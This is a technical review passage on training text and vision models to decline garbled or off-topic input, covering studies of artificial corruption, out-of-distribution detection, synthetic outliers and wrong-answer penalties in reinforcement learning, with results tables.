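| QQP (paraphrase) | 90.7 | 90.3 / 29.2 | 90.3 / 88.7 | 90.1 / 95.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 89.5 | 89.5 / 36.8 | 88.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 99.8 |
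| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.0 | 90.4 / 35.8 | 92.7 / 95.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 |

The threshold alone missed more than 40% of the damaged inputs on every dataset. The extra label caught the most on every dataset and lowered accuracy by at most two points. However, its lead over entropy training may not be meaningful. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) compared an extra class, a loss that lowers confidence and a separate yes-or-no detector, and found that they performed similarly when trained in the same way. Choosing the damaged examples well probably matters more than choosing between these methods.

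The accuracy figures do not separate false declines from wrong labels. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, measured false declines directly. They trained BERT on equal numbers of intact and shuffled examples, with an extra label for the shuffled ones. Some shuffles moved single words, and others moved blocks of two or three. On MNLI, the model rejected 95% to 99% of shuffled pairs and about 1.3% of intact ones.

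That model also worked on ANLI, a set of inference pairs it had not been trained on. It rejected 94% to 100% of the shuffled pairs and at most 1.3% of the intact ones. So what it learned also applied to new text, although the damage was the same kind as in training.

Training on shuffled text also changed how the model handled intact sentences. Inference models often treat a sentence as entailing any part of itself, so they may label "The guard near the passenger slept" as entailing "The passenger slept." On a set of such examples, ordinary BERT correctly rejected entailment in 0.6% of cases, and the model trained on shuffles did so in 38%. The shuffle-trained model was still wrong most of the time, but it seems to have learned something about what word order means. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because the test sentences were not shuffled and a detector of shuffling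 would have nothing to detect.

### Training on one kind of damage and testing on another

The 97.1% for MNLI is little evidence about the second premise, because the test inputs came from the same nine programs as the training examples. A model could reach that figure by learning a separate mark for each program. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues therefore trained nine models with the extra label, each on the output of a single program, and tested each model on all nine. The table gives the percentage of damaged inputs that each model rejected, rounded to whole numbers.

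| Trained on | Sort | Reverse | Shuffle | CopySort | Replace | Repeat | Drop | CopyOne | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 41 | 77 | 29 | 89 | 49 |
| Reverse | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 33 | 75 | 18 | 87 | 46 |
| Shuffle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 49 | 81 | 33 | 84 | 52 |
| CopySort | 75 | 78 | 68 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Replace | 50 | 87 | 49 | 4 | 99 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 65 |
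| Repeat | 81 | 97 | 79 | 99 | 22 | 100 | 33 | 99 | 58 |
| Drop | 91 | 95 | 94 | 98 | 83 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 42 |
| CopyOne | 55 | 80 | 50 | 11 | 45 | 56 | 16 | 100 | 13 |
| Translate | 25 | 41 | 21 | 37 | 77 | 65 | 59 | 79 | 99 |

The models rejected an average of 99% of inputs with the kind of damage they were trained on. For other kinds of damage, the average was 60%, and rates ranged from 0.05% to almost 100%.

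The models trained on Sort, Reverse and Shuffle were very good at rejecting text damaged by one another's programs and by CopySort. The Sort model rejected 99% of shuffled text, so it had not simply learned to spot alphabetical order. But all of these programs keep every word of a text and break up its order, so a model could reject their output by checking whether neighbouring words normally occur together. Drop removes words and keeps the rest in their original order, and the three models rejected only 18% to 33% of its output. The crowd workers had judged 86% of Drop's output incomprehensible, so mislabelled examples can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

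The model trained on CopySort is the clearest case of a shortcut. CopySort gives both texts the same words, so the model could learn to reject pairs with identical vocabulary. The model caught only 0.7% of Drop's output and 0.05% of Translate's, which lack that feature. The model trained on Replace, which scatters random tokens through a text, caught only 4% of CopySort's output, which contains no random tokens.

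Gupta and colleagues conclude that training against one program helps against others of the same class, and that Drop and Translate need training examples of their own. The first conclusion holds for the programs that only reorder words but not for the four that use token importance, since the model trained on Repeat caught 22% of Replace's output and the one trained on CopyOne caught 16% of Drop's.

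Transfer also ran mostly one way. The model trained on Drop caught 91% of sorted text, while the model trained on Sort caught 29% of Drop's output. The Drop model had the best average on unfamiliar damage, at 87%. This may be because deletion adds no repeated or random words and keeps the order intact, so the model has to rely on broken grammar and missing content, which most of the other programs cause too. Or the Drop model may have been readier to reject any text. There is no way to tell from the table, because it has no figures for intact text. Other results are harder to explain, such as the Replace model catching 87% of reversed text but only 49% of shuffled text.

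A model that had learned to recognise unintelligible text would have rejected most of the output of every program, whichever one it was trained on. None of the nine models did, though the Drop model came close. In this experiment, the second premise is therefore false for most single programs and partly true for the best one. Unless training on several kinds of damage at once works much better, the case for artificial corruption depends on the fourth premise, that real garbled input resembles the artificial kind.

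### The same question for images

Vision researchers had met this problem earlier. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers from scratch on photographs with one kind of distortion and tested them on others. The classifiers had to name the object despite the damage, choosing from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Each network was more accurate than people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

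They then trained on several distortions at once, which is nearer to what a developer would do, but variety alone did not help much with a new kind. They trained one network on every kind except uniform noise, and another on every kind except salt-and-pepper noise. Both were highly accurate on the eight kinds used in their training but only 11% to 14% accurate on the one left out, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

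Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a more encouraging result. They took a network trained on clean photographs and trained it further with random noise on half of the images. Its accuracy on blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, none of which it had trained on, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise, and their own results depended heavily on choosing the right strength. This is a drawback when training a model to decline, because damage mild enough for the training to carry over to other kinds may leave the query readable.

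Results also conflict on whether to vary the strength of the noise. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies it so that the network does not memorise noise of one fixed strength. Rusak and colleagues got better transfer to other corruptions from a single well-chosen strength (47.1%) than from a mixture (45.2%). *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that noise training made a network worse on weather and digital corruptions.

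Much of this variation may depend on how similar the damage used in training is to the damage used in testing. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) devised a measure of this similarity and found that it strongly predicted performance. Several popular training methods did markedly worse on corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones. The word salad table shows a similar pattern, with near-perfect transfer among programs that reorder words and poor transfer from those programs to deletion.

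Newer vision models handle unfamiliar damage much better. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, so the failures of 2018 do not show how well current models handle distorted images. Training on the exact distortions still made a large difference, raising one strong model's accuracy from 25% to 67% on photographs covered in stickers and from 45% to 81% on the mosaics. The paper suggests that the trained model probably relied on features that people do not use.

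All of these networks learned to interpret damaged input, whereas the railway assistant has to learn to reject it. Hendrycks and colleagues tried something closer to this when they trained a classifier to be unsure about images with added noise, hoping it would also be unsure about other unfamiliar images. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and detected new kinds of unfamiliar image no better than before. They report this in one sentence, without figures, but it is the outcome that the second premise rules out. Training on a large and varied collection of real images worked much better. For a classifier of small photographs in ten categories, it raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar images from 89% to 98%.

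### A test that separates the two explanations

Testing the second premise requires examples that are either unintelligible or marked by the program's traces, but not both. Suppose a developer has trained the railway assistant to decline queries damaged by Sort. The last two columns show what two hypothetical models would do.

| Query | Readable? | Alphabetical? | Model that recognises unintelligibility | Model that recognises alphabetical order |
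|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Leeds train late? | Yes | No | Answers | Answers |
| a Can first from full I if is later Leeds my on one the ticket train use York | No | Yes | Declines | Declines |
| Any delays from Leeds today? | Yes | Yes | Answers | Declines |
| lkjhg fdsa poiu | No | No | Declines | Answers |

The models behave identically on the first two queries and differently on the other two, but an ordinary test set contains only queries like the first two. The words in "Any delays from Leeds today?" happen to be in alphabetical order, but the query makes sense, so declining it is a false decline caused by the shortcut.

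A developer can easily produce many queries like the fourth by keeping one kind of damage out of training and testing on it. The developer should hold out a whole family of programs rather than one program, because a model trained on Sort can do well on Shuffle just by recognising disordered words. A stricter test would train on programs that remove or replace words, then test on queries that people could not read after full letter shuffling or script substitution. The developer should leave out each family in turn and give more weight to the worst result than to the average. For example, the model trained on Shuffle averaged 75% on unfamiliar damage but scored 33% on Drop.

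The test also has to include intact queries, to expose a model that declines everything. Queries like the third in the table, which have the program's trace but a clear meaning, are harder to find. Some can be made by damaging a query lightly, such as by masking one unimportant word.

Keeping a kind of damage out of the rejection training doesn't guarantee that the model has never seen it. Li, Klein and colleagues designed new distortions because blur, noise and compression artefacts are already common in the web images on which large vision models train. Misspelt words and lookalike letters are presumably common in web text too, so a language model that does well on them may have learned about them before the rejection training. This makes no difference to a passenger who wants a sensible reply, but the developer could wrongly credit the artificial examples for the result. Running the same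 test on the model before the rejection training would show how much the examples added.

Real garbled queries would make the best held-out set, since nobody generated them with a program. They would also be the best training examples. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) ranks artificial examples as the least informative, below real data borrowed from elsewhere and well below true anomalies. It also cites work in which a few labelled anomalies significantly improved detection. A developer who has collected 50 real garbled queries therefore has to decide how many to train on and how many to keep for the test.

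## From damaged text to intact text on unfamiliar subjects

Testing on real garbled queries would show whether training on artificial damage works for the input developers had in mind. The third premise extends to intact text on unfamiliar subjects. If it holds, a railway assistant trained on damaged train queries should also become more likely to decline the question about the bakery in Leeds.

Jang and Lukasiewicz tested a version of this claim in 2021 on five language models that are small by current standards. On one dataset their method raised the AUROC by about 50 points. But the kind of damage that worked best there did badly on another dataset, for reasons that probably make the result less general than it looks.

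### Training on damaged headlines and tweets

The experiment used three public datasets. A classifier sorted headlines from AG's News into four topics, marked article titles from Fake News as real or fake, and sorted tweets about COVID-19 from Corona Tweets into five classes of sentiment. Each dataset served in turn as the home data, the text the classifier trained on. The foreign text was the tweets when the classifier trained on either set of headlines, and both sets of headlines when it trained on the tweets.

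Jang and Lukasiewicz tested their classifiers only on intact text, so a high score here means that a classifier was less confident about ordinary tweets than about ordinary headlines, or the reverse. It is not evidence that the classifier would decline a garbled query.

The noise sentences were meant to keep some of the form of the in-distribution sentences while still counting as out-of-distribution. A sentence that keeps none of that form is too easy to tell from real text to teach the classifier much.

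A program picked one of three operations at random for each sentence. Deletion removed words, permutation shuffled them, and replacement swapped words for random strings of letters and digits. Replacement turned "How mars fooled the world" into "06B mars fooled the SD8EG". Corruption rates were much lower for short texts than for long ones. Deletion removed each word with a 5% probability in AG's News, where headlines average about 10 tokens, and a 40% probability in Corona Tweets, where tweets average about 42.

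The training then pulls the prediction on noise towards equal probabilities, which is also the aim of the entropy training that Gupta and colleagues used. The loss is

*L* = *L*(intact) + JSD(*p*, *u*),

where *p* is the prediction for a damaged sentence and *u* gives every label the same probability. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If *m* is the average of *p* and *u*, then

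JSD(*p*, *u*) = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *u* ln(*u*/*m*).

If a railway assistant gives its four labels probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between those probabilities and a uniform distribution is about 0.32 nats. It is zero when all four probabilities are 0.25.

The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for telling home text from foreign text. The first three rows are for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The last is for a naive Bayes classifier, a much older method that uses word counts.

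| Training | AG's News as home | Fake News as home | Corona Tweets as home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 | 59.9 | 41.6 |
| With all three kinds of noise | 82.1 | 76.6 | 88.9 |
| With the best choice of noise | 92.9 | 80.2 | 92.6 |
| Naive Bayes, no noise | 83.1 | 52.1 | 73.2 |

The 41.6% means that the ordinary classifier was generally more confident about headlines than about the tweets it had trained on. Noise training reversed this, and DistilBERT's F1 score on its original task fell by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. The other four models had similar results. The gain on AG's News is less impressive, because the full mixture of noise left DistilBERT slightly behind naive Bayes, and another model, ELECTRA, improved only from 79.1% to 79.9%.

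Two control experiments suggest that the damaged text was responsible for the improvement. In the first, Jang and Lukasiewicz applied the same penalty to intact home sentences, which made the classifier less confident in general. In the second, they added random numbers to the model's internal representation of each sentence instead of changing its words. With Corona Tweets as the home data, the AUROC was 44.3% in the first experiment and 40.1% in the second, both close to the ordinary classifier's.

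If the developer set the threshold to make the two error rates equal, even the best classifier for Corona Tweets would decline about 14% of tweets and accept about 14% of headlines. A service where nearly all the input is on the subject would then make many false declines.

The results in the best row are also somewhat inflated, because Jang and Lukasiewicz chose the noise rates and the best combination using validation scores that compare how the classifier treats home text and foreign text. A developer without foreign text could not make that choice, and would do better to expect results like those in the row for all three kinds, or slightly worse.

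### Why the best damage differed

They also trained DistilBERT on each kind of noise alone. These AUROC figures come from the validation data, so they differ a little from those above.

| Noise in training | AG's News as home | Fake News as home | Corona Tweets as home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 64.6 | 71.8 | 95.0 |
| Permutation only | 76.3 | 59.4 | 78.8 |
| Replacement only | 93.6 | 83.8 | 70.6 |
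| All three | 87.6 | 83.5 | 92.4 |

Deletion was the best choice for tweets and the worst for AG's News, where it did significantly worse than no noise. Jang and Lukasiewicz attribute this to length. At a rate of 5%, deletion turned "HP shares tumble on profit news" into "HP shares tumble profit news", which is still plainly a business headline. This example breaks the second condition, so the first premise fails too. They advise leaving out deletion and permutation when a dataset has many short sentences, and most queries to a railway assistant are short.

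But length doesn't explain everything. Replacement left many headlines readable too. A careful labeller would have called "Venezuela opposition holds 0MUFHF vote" answerable, because it is recognisably world news, yet training on such sentences produced the best classifier for AG's News. Replacement did worst on the tweets, where the sentences were long and the program replaced a quarter of the words.

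Another explanation is that the best damage made the home text look like the foreign text. Headlines are short and often omit small words, so a tweet that has lost 40% of its words looks something like a headline. Tweets often contain usernames and run-together hashtags, which a tokeniser would split into rare pieces, much as it would split "SD8EG". Jang and Lukasiewicz did not test this explanation, and it may be wrong. If it is right, the classifiers learned to recognise a style that happened to match the test, and training on tweets with missing words would not make a classifier less confident on, say, tweets about football.

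This would be easy to check with foreign text in the same style as the home text, such as the bakery question, which is the same sort of sentence as a question about trains. None of the three pairs of datasets includes a case like that. A tweet and a headline differ in length, vocabulary and purpose as well as in subject.

### Changing the request and keeping the sentence

Researchers who work on dialogue systems were concerned from the start with intact requests that a system doesn't support. In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) give the example of "Turn on the Bluetooth please", sent to a phone that has no Bluetooth. The phone's assistant supports many requests of the form "Turn on ... please", so its classifier is likely to assign high confidence to this one. Zheng and colleagues argue that the most useful training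 examples look like supported requests but match none of them.

To make such examples, Zheng and colleagues trained a network to compress each query into a short code and then rebuild the query. A generator then learned to produce fake codes that another network could not tell from real ones, so the text rebuilt from them would resemble users' queries. A classifier in the same system steered the generator towards text with no clear intent. The method can also learn from unlabelled user logs, which a company is more likely to have than labelled examples.

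Jang and Lukasiewicz ran this generator on their own datasets, again with DistilBERT. On AG's News it reached an AUROC of 84.7%, better than the full mixture of crude noise but well below replacement alone. On Fake News it scored 38.2% and on Corona Tweets 26.8%, both worse than ordinary training. It also cut the tweet classifier's F1 score on sentiment from 81.6% to 29.3%. They suspect that the generator failed on longer texts and produced defective ones. These results are weak evidence about short commands, because Jang and Lukasiewicz were testing a competitor to their own method on kinds of text for which it was not designed. The results do illustrate their complaint that a classifier trained this way depends on how good the generator is.

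Later methods alter real queries instead of generating whole ones. Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, start from queries such as "How much did I spend this week" and replace the word that carries the intent, which gives "How much did I drink this week". To find that word, they score each word *w* for an intent *y* by adding up

ln *p*(*w* | preceding words, *y*) − ln *p*(*w* | preceding words)

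over every place where *w* occurs in queries with that intent. Suppose that "spend" has a probability of 0.4 after "How much did I" in queries about spending, and 0.02 in English generally. That occurrence adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to its score. A word such as "much" is about as likely in either case and adds almost nothing.

The replacement has to fit the rest of the sentence but be improbable in the queries the assistant already supports. "Drink" meets both conditions. Some replacements will be poor, so Ouyang and colleagues estimate how removing each generated query from the training set would change the error on ordinary queries, and give less weight to those whose removal would reduce it. They report that the generated queries improved detection on CLINC150 and on SNIPS, a public set of voice-assistant queries. The test queries in both datasets were well formed.

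*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reverses a method for attacking classifiers, in which an attacker changes a word to alter the classifier's label without altering the meaning. OutFlip looks for changes that alter the meaning but leave the label the same. It finds the word whose removal would most reduce the classifier's score for the right intent, and swaps it for an unrelated word that barely affects the classifier's output. It keeps the result only if the classifier still gives the old label, which is now wrong. The developer retrains the classifier with these examples and repeats the process, three times in the main experiments.

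Choi and colleagues tested this by leaving some intents out of training and using queries with those intents as foreign text. This test is much closer to the bakery question than one that pairs headlines with tweets, because both kinds of query come from the same users and the same service. On SNIPS, with a quarter of the intents known, OutFlip raised the average F1 score of a simple classifier with a confidence threshold from 34.1% to 79.9%. With three quarters known, the score rose from 73.3% to 88.9%. A classifier that already had a better detection method gained much less, from 88.3% to 90.1% in one case.

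On a Korean set of queries with three quarters of the intents known, OutFlip made all six classifiers worse by 2.0 to 4.9 points. To find out why, Choi and colleagues compared the word embeddings, the lists of numbers OutFlip uses to judge whether two words are related. The English embeddings solved 83.2% of a set of word analogies, and the Korean ones only 51.3%. If OutFlip treats a near-synonym as an unrelated word, the altered query keeps its intent and the "decline" label is wrong. So the first premise matters here too, although OutFlip damages the meaning of the text instead of its form.

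These methods address the third premise only by no longer damaging text to create examples. "How much did I drink this week" is readable, so a classifier that learns to decline it learns something about which subjects the assistant covers but gets no training on unreadable text.

### Stand-ins from a language model

A developer can ask a capable language model to write foreign text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write the examples and trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, with an extra label for them. For foreign text in the same domain as the home data, the prompt included some home examples. For text from a distant domain, Llama 3 first wrote a few examples, then used them as a guide for the rest. A filter removed repetitive and badly formed output.

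The experiments used two sets of home data. One was Civil Comments, a set of online comments that a classifier marks as toxic or not. The other was the replies about unethical but non-violent behaviour in BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies sorted by type of harm. The table shows the share of foreign text accepted when the threshold accepted 95% of home text, so lower is better. "Best score" is the best of four methods that compute a score, such as confidence, from a classifier trained only on home data. The last column is for a model trained on real text of the kind used in the test.

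| Home data | Foreign text | Best score | Llama 3 stand-ins | Real foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Python problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews | 61.9 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Civil Comments | Machine-written text for hate speech detection | 83.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
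| BeaverTails | Python problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | Other types of harm, set A | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| BeaverTails | Other types of harm, set B | 91.7 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

The stand-ins worked perfectly on maths and programming, where the ordinary scores often failed badly. On other types of harm within BeaverTails, more than half of the foreign text went undetected. Trying to separate such similar text also reduced accuracy on the home task from 83.5% to 68.9% for set A. Training on real foreign text did better, but accuracy still fell to 73.5%, so the stand-ins explain only part of the problem.

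The zeros depend on knowing which kinds of foreign text to expect. Abbas and colleagues had Llama 3 write separate stand-ins for the different kinds in the tests, which a developer who doesn't know what users will send cannot do. In a more informative further experiment, a model trained on stand-ins for machine-written toxic text and for maths problems let through none of the Python problems, although it had not trained on any. This shows transfer between kinds of foreign text, but it was probably not a hard case, because Python problems are about as far from online comments as maths problems are.

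Using the much smaller Llama 3 8B as the writer only raised the share of film reviews that got through from 10.2% to 13.6%. The method can therefore use little enough compute to compete with artificial corruption, at least for detecting intact text on other subjects.

### Noise, real outliers and corrupted images

If real text from elsewhere works better than stand-ins, a developer might collect some without trying to match what users will send. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2018 for three small text classifiers, using sentences from Wikipedia as the foreign examples. The average AUROC on several other kinds of foreign text rose from 82.1% to 99.3% for a classifier that sorts questions by type, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for one that labels film reviews. They found it important to process the Wikipedia text to look more like the classifier's own data, because otherwise the classifier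 could rely on easy cues to tell the two apart.

Their work on images directly compares artificial examples with real ones. Besides the random noise that the classifier memorised, they tried a generator trained to produce images near the edge of the classifier's training data. On small photographs in ten categories, the generator raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training with real photographs from the web raised it to 97.2%. On a similar set with 100 categories, the average rose from 67.2% to 69.3% and then to 77.9%.

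Variety mattered as well as realism. When Hendrycks and colleagues drew the foreign examples from another set of photographs, a classifier improved as the number of categories of foreign image rose from 10 to 30, but hardly improved beyond 50. In another experiment, they gave extra weight to the foreign images that were hardest for the classifier to recognise. It became better at detecting the hardest images but slightly worse at detecting noise. A developer who trains a model only on subtle cases such as the bakery question should therefore not assume that it will also learn to decline gibberish.

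Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, got far better results from artificial damage. Starting with the 100-category photographs, they used 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each and at first treated every corrupted image as foreign. This improved detection of foreign images but lowered accuracy on the home task from 79.2% to 76.6%, presumably because the mildly corrupted images still showed their subjects clearly.

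They then set each image's label according to its damage. For each kind and strength of corruption, they measured how often an ordinary classifier still named the object correctly. If it was right 60% of the time after a certain blur, every image with that blur got a label that put 0.6 on the true category and split the other 0.4 equally among the remaining 99. An image with very light damage counts as almost entirely familiar, while one with very heavy damage counts as foreign because its label is close to uniform. Lang and colleagues used a similar idea when they gave soft labels to artificial queries, but they based the labels on neighbouring queries instead of measured accuracy.

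With this training, the classifier kept its accuracy on home images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of home images, it rejected an average of 86.0% of foreign ones, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained on real web images using the method of Hendrycks and colleagues rejected 42.8%.

This result is compatible with the earlier failure with noise, because most of the gain came from other kinds of damage. When Techapanurak and colleagues used only random noise of the same type (Gaussian), the classifier rejected 37.2% of foreign images. With only a change of contrast, it rejected 26.8%, little better than with no corruption. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, alone raised the figure to 77.9%. One well-chosen kind of damage can therefore produce most of the gain, but the study gives developers no way to predict which one, and the best policy was to use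 all 15.

The averages also obscure that training on corrupted images made the classifier worse at rejecting the unfamiliar images most like its training data. These images came from the ten-category set, whose photographs have the same size and style but show different objects. The ordinary classifier rejected 22.4% of them, while the one trained on corrupted images rejected only 14.4%. Corruption training lowered the AUROC on this pair from 78.8% to 72.2%, while training on real web images raised it to 81.9%. When the two sets swapped roles, corruption training lowered the AUROC slightly, from 86.5% to 85.6%.

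Training on damaged images made classifiers much less confident about pictures that looked different, but no less confident about similar-looking pictures of other things. The bakery question is the closest text equivalent of those similar-looking pictures. If text behaves the same way, a developer who wants the railway assistant to decline the bakery question has to train it on intact questions about bakeries and other subjects, even if it has already been trained on damaged ones.

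## Chat models trained to decline, and transfer to other tasks

A chat model can decline in words, so it doesn't need an extra label or a confidence threshold. It also receives a wider range of questions than a classifier, including readable ones that lack a necessary fact, like the question about the dog's prednisone. The third premise covers those questions too, so a model trained on damaged text should detect that the owner never gave the dog's weight.

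None of the studies reported here trains a chat model to decline truncated, shuffled, masked or respelled text, so their evidence is indirect. Most instead use a language model to change the meaning of an answerable question, or of the material it refers to, so that the question still reads well but has no answer.

### What models do when the prompt lets them decline

Some models decline bad input without special training if the prompt allows it. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), Wang and Nalisnick tested six vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025, which take a picture and a text prompt and write a reply. The models sorted 1,000 photographs into ten categories, and their accuracy fell as the researchers added more random noise to the photographs.

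Wang and Nalisnick then added a sentence telling the models to answer "unknown" if a picture was too ambiguous. The models rejected more pictures as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the pictures they didn't reject was much higher, and almost perfect in several settings. Blur and pixelation gave similar results. Llama 3.2 11B had called a cat in one noisy picture a dog, but it answered "unknown" when the sentence was added. Some larger models rejected that picture even without the sentence.

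This test is the closest of the chat-model tests here to garbled queries, because heavy noise can leave nothing to recognise in a picture. However, accuracy on the pictures the model didn't reject doesn't show how many of the rejected ones it would have classified correctly.

False declines can be counted in two further tests. One mixed 1,800 clean photographs from the ten categories with 1,200 of other things. In the other, models had to judge whether each of 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) was normal, with 500 drawings of random lines mixed in. The false declines below are calculated from the precision and recall that Wang and Nalisnick report. All figures are percentages.

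| Model | Other photographs declined | False declines, photographs | Random lines declined | False declines, ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72 | 0.4 | 31 | 7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76 | 1.9 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78 | 0.4 | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 | 1.2 | 97 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99 | 1.6 | 100 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 2.4 | 100 | 89 |

GPT-4o-mini declined 100% of the random lines, but also 89% of the real ECGs. Some of those declines may have been reasonable, since the prompt allowed "unknown" for any ECG the model couldn't classify. But a system that declined so many real ECGs would be useless to a doctor, and someone who saw only the result for random lines would think it worked perfectly.

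Allowing the models to decline made little difference with galaxies. The models became less accurate as human annotators disagreed more about a galaxy's shape, and did not decline enough of the unclear images to make up for it. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models knew too little about galaxies to recognise an unclear one. To check, they had each model write 20 captions per image and measured how much the captions differed. The captions varied more as photographs got noisier, but varied equally for clear and ambiguous galaxies.

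Telling models they could decline also had little effect on text questions they were likely to get wrong. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The questions came from school arithmetic, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed this. The same permission worked much better for photographs, perhaps because noise is visible in a picture, while a question doesn't show whether a model is likely to get it wrong.

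### Training on queries paired with replies

If the prompt isn't enough, the developer can train the model. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which uses pairs of queries and good replies. For "the leave, which?" the reply might be "I can't make out your question. Could you type it again?" Training then reduces

−Σ ln *p*(next token of the reply | query and earlier tokens of the reply),

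where the sum runs over the reply. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.1. The training set must also contain intact queries with ordinary answers, or the model will learn to ask everyone to retype.

Fine-tuning can teach a chat model a shortcut, just as it can a classifier. *SEMANTIC FLIP* (2026), which deals with robots that answer questions about places they have filmed, cites earlier work on the same task in which the best fine-tuned model spotted unanswerable questions about as well as a simple classifier that saw only the text. The wording must therefore have revealed that many of the questions were unanswerable, and the fine-tuned model may have made little use of the video.

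### A reward that makes guessing costly

The other main method is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual scoring gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than declining. Mohamadi and colleagues changed this to +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *L* for a wrong answer.

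Suppose the model's answer has probability *p* of being right. Its average reward for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*.

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With *L* = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, while one with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. With *L* = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

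No answer to a garbled query is right. If the scoring program marks every answer to it wrong, then *p* = 0, answering scores −*L*, and declining is better for any penalty above zero. The size of *L* matters when the model can't tell whether a query is garbled. Suppose the model would answer the query correctly 95% of the time if it were intelligible. With *L* = 4, it should answer only if its overall chance of being correct exceeds 80%, so the chance that the query is intelligible must exceed 0.80/0.95, or about 84%.

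A developer could instead score answers against the original, undamaged query. Nobody would then have to decide which damaged queries are still answerable, because the model would earn points whenever it recovered the meaning. But it would also earn points for lucky guesses. If 30% of the queries that a program cut down to "When does the" were originally about the last train to Leeds, a model could answer that question every time. With *L* = 4, this would earn an average of 0.3 − 2.8 = −2.5, so the model would learn to decline. With *L* = 0.25, it would earn 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125, so the model would learn to guess, even though 70% of those queries were about something else.

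Mohamadi and colleagues trained only on questions that had right answers, so the models could learn to recognize when they were likely to be wrong, but not when a question was unanswerable. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of *L* = 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With *L* = 20, it declined everything.

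The penalty also reduced the number of right answers from a somewhat larger model trained on competition maths problems. Without a penalty, the model got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong. With *L* = 1 it got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, which is a good trade-off. With *L* = 10 it got only 2.8% wrong, but it declined 34.4% of the problems and got only 62.9% right, so it lost about three right answers for each error it avoided compared with no penalty. Training one model and setting the penalty in the prompt would be convenient, but raising the prompted penalty from 0 to 10 increased the share of declined problems by only 8 points, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

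They tested transfer on medical questions by training on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice set whose questions are typically 11 words long, and testing on MedQA, where a typical question describes a patient in 114 words. The table gives percentages.

| *L* | Threshold | MedMCQA: answered | Right when answered | MedQA: answered | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100.0 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 52.5 |
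| 1 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 59.3 | 75.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 21.1 | 75.5 | 26.0 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 7.3 | 87.0 | 5.6 | 85.7 |

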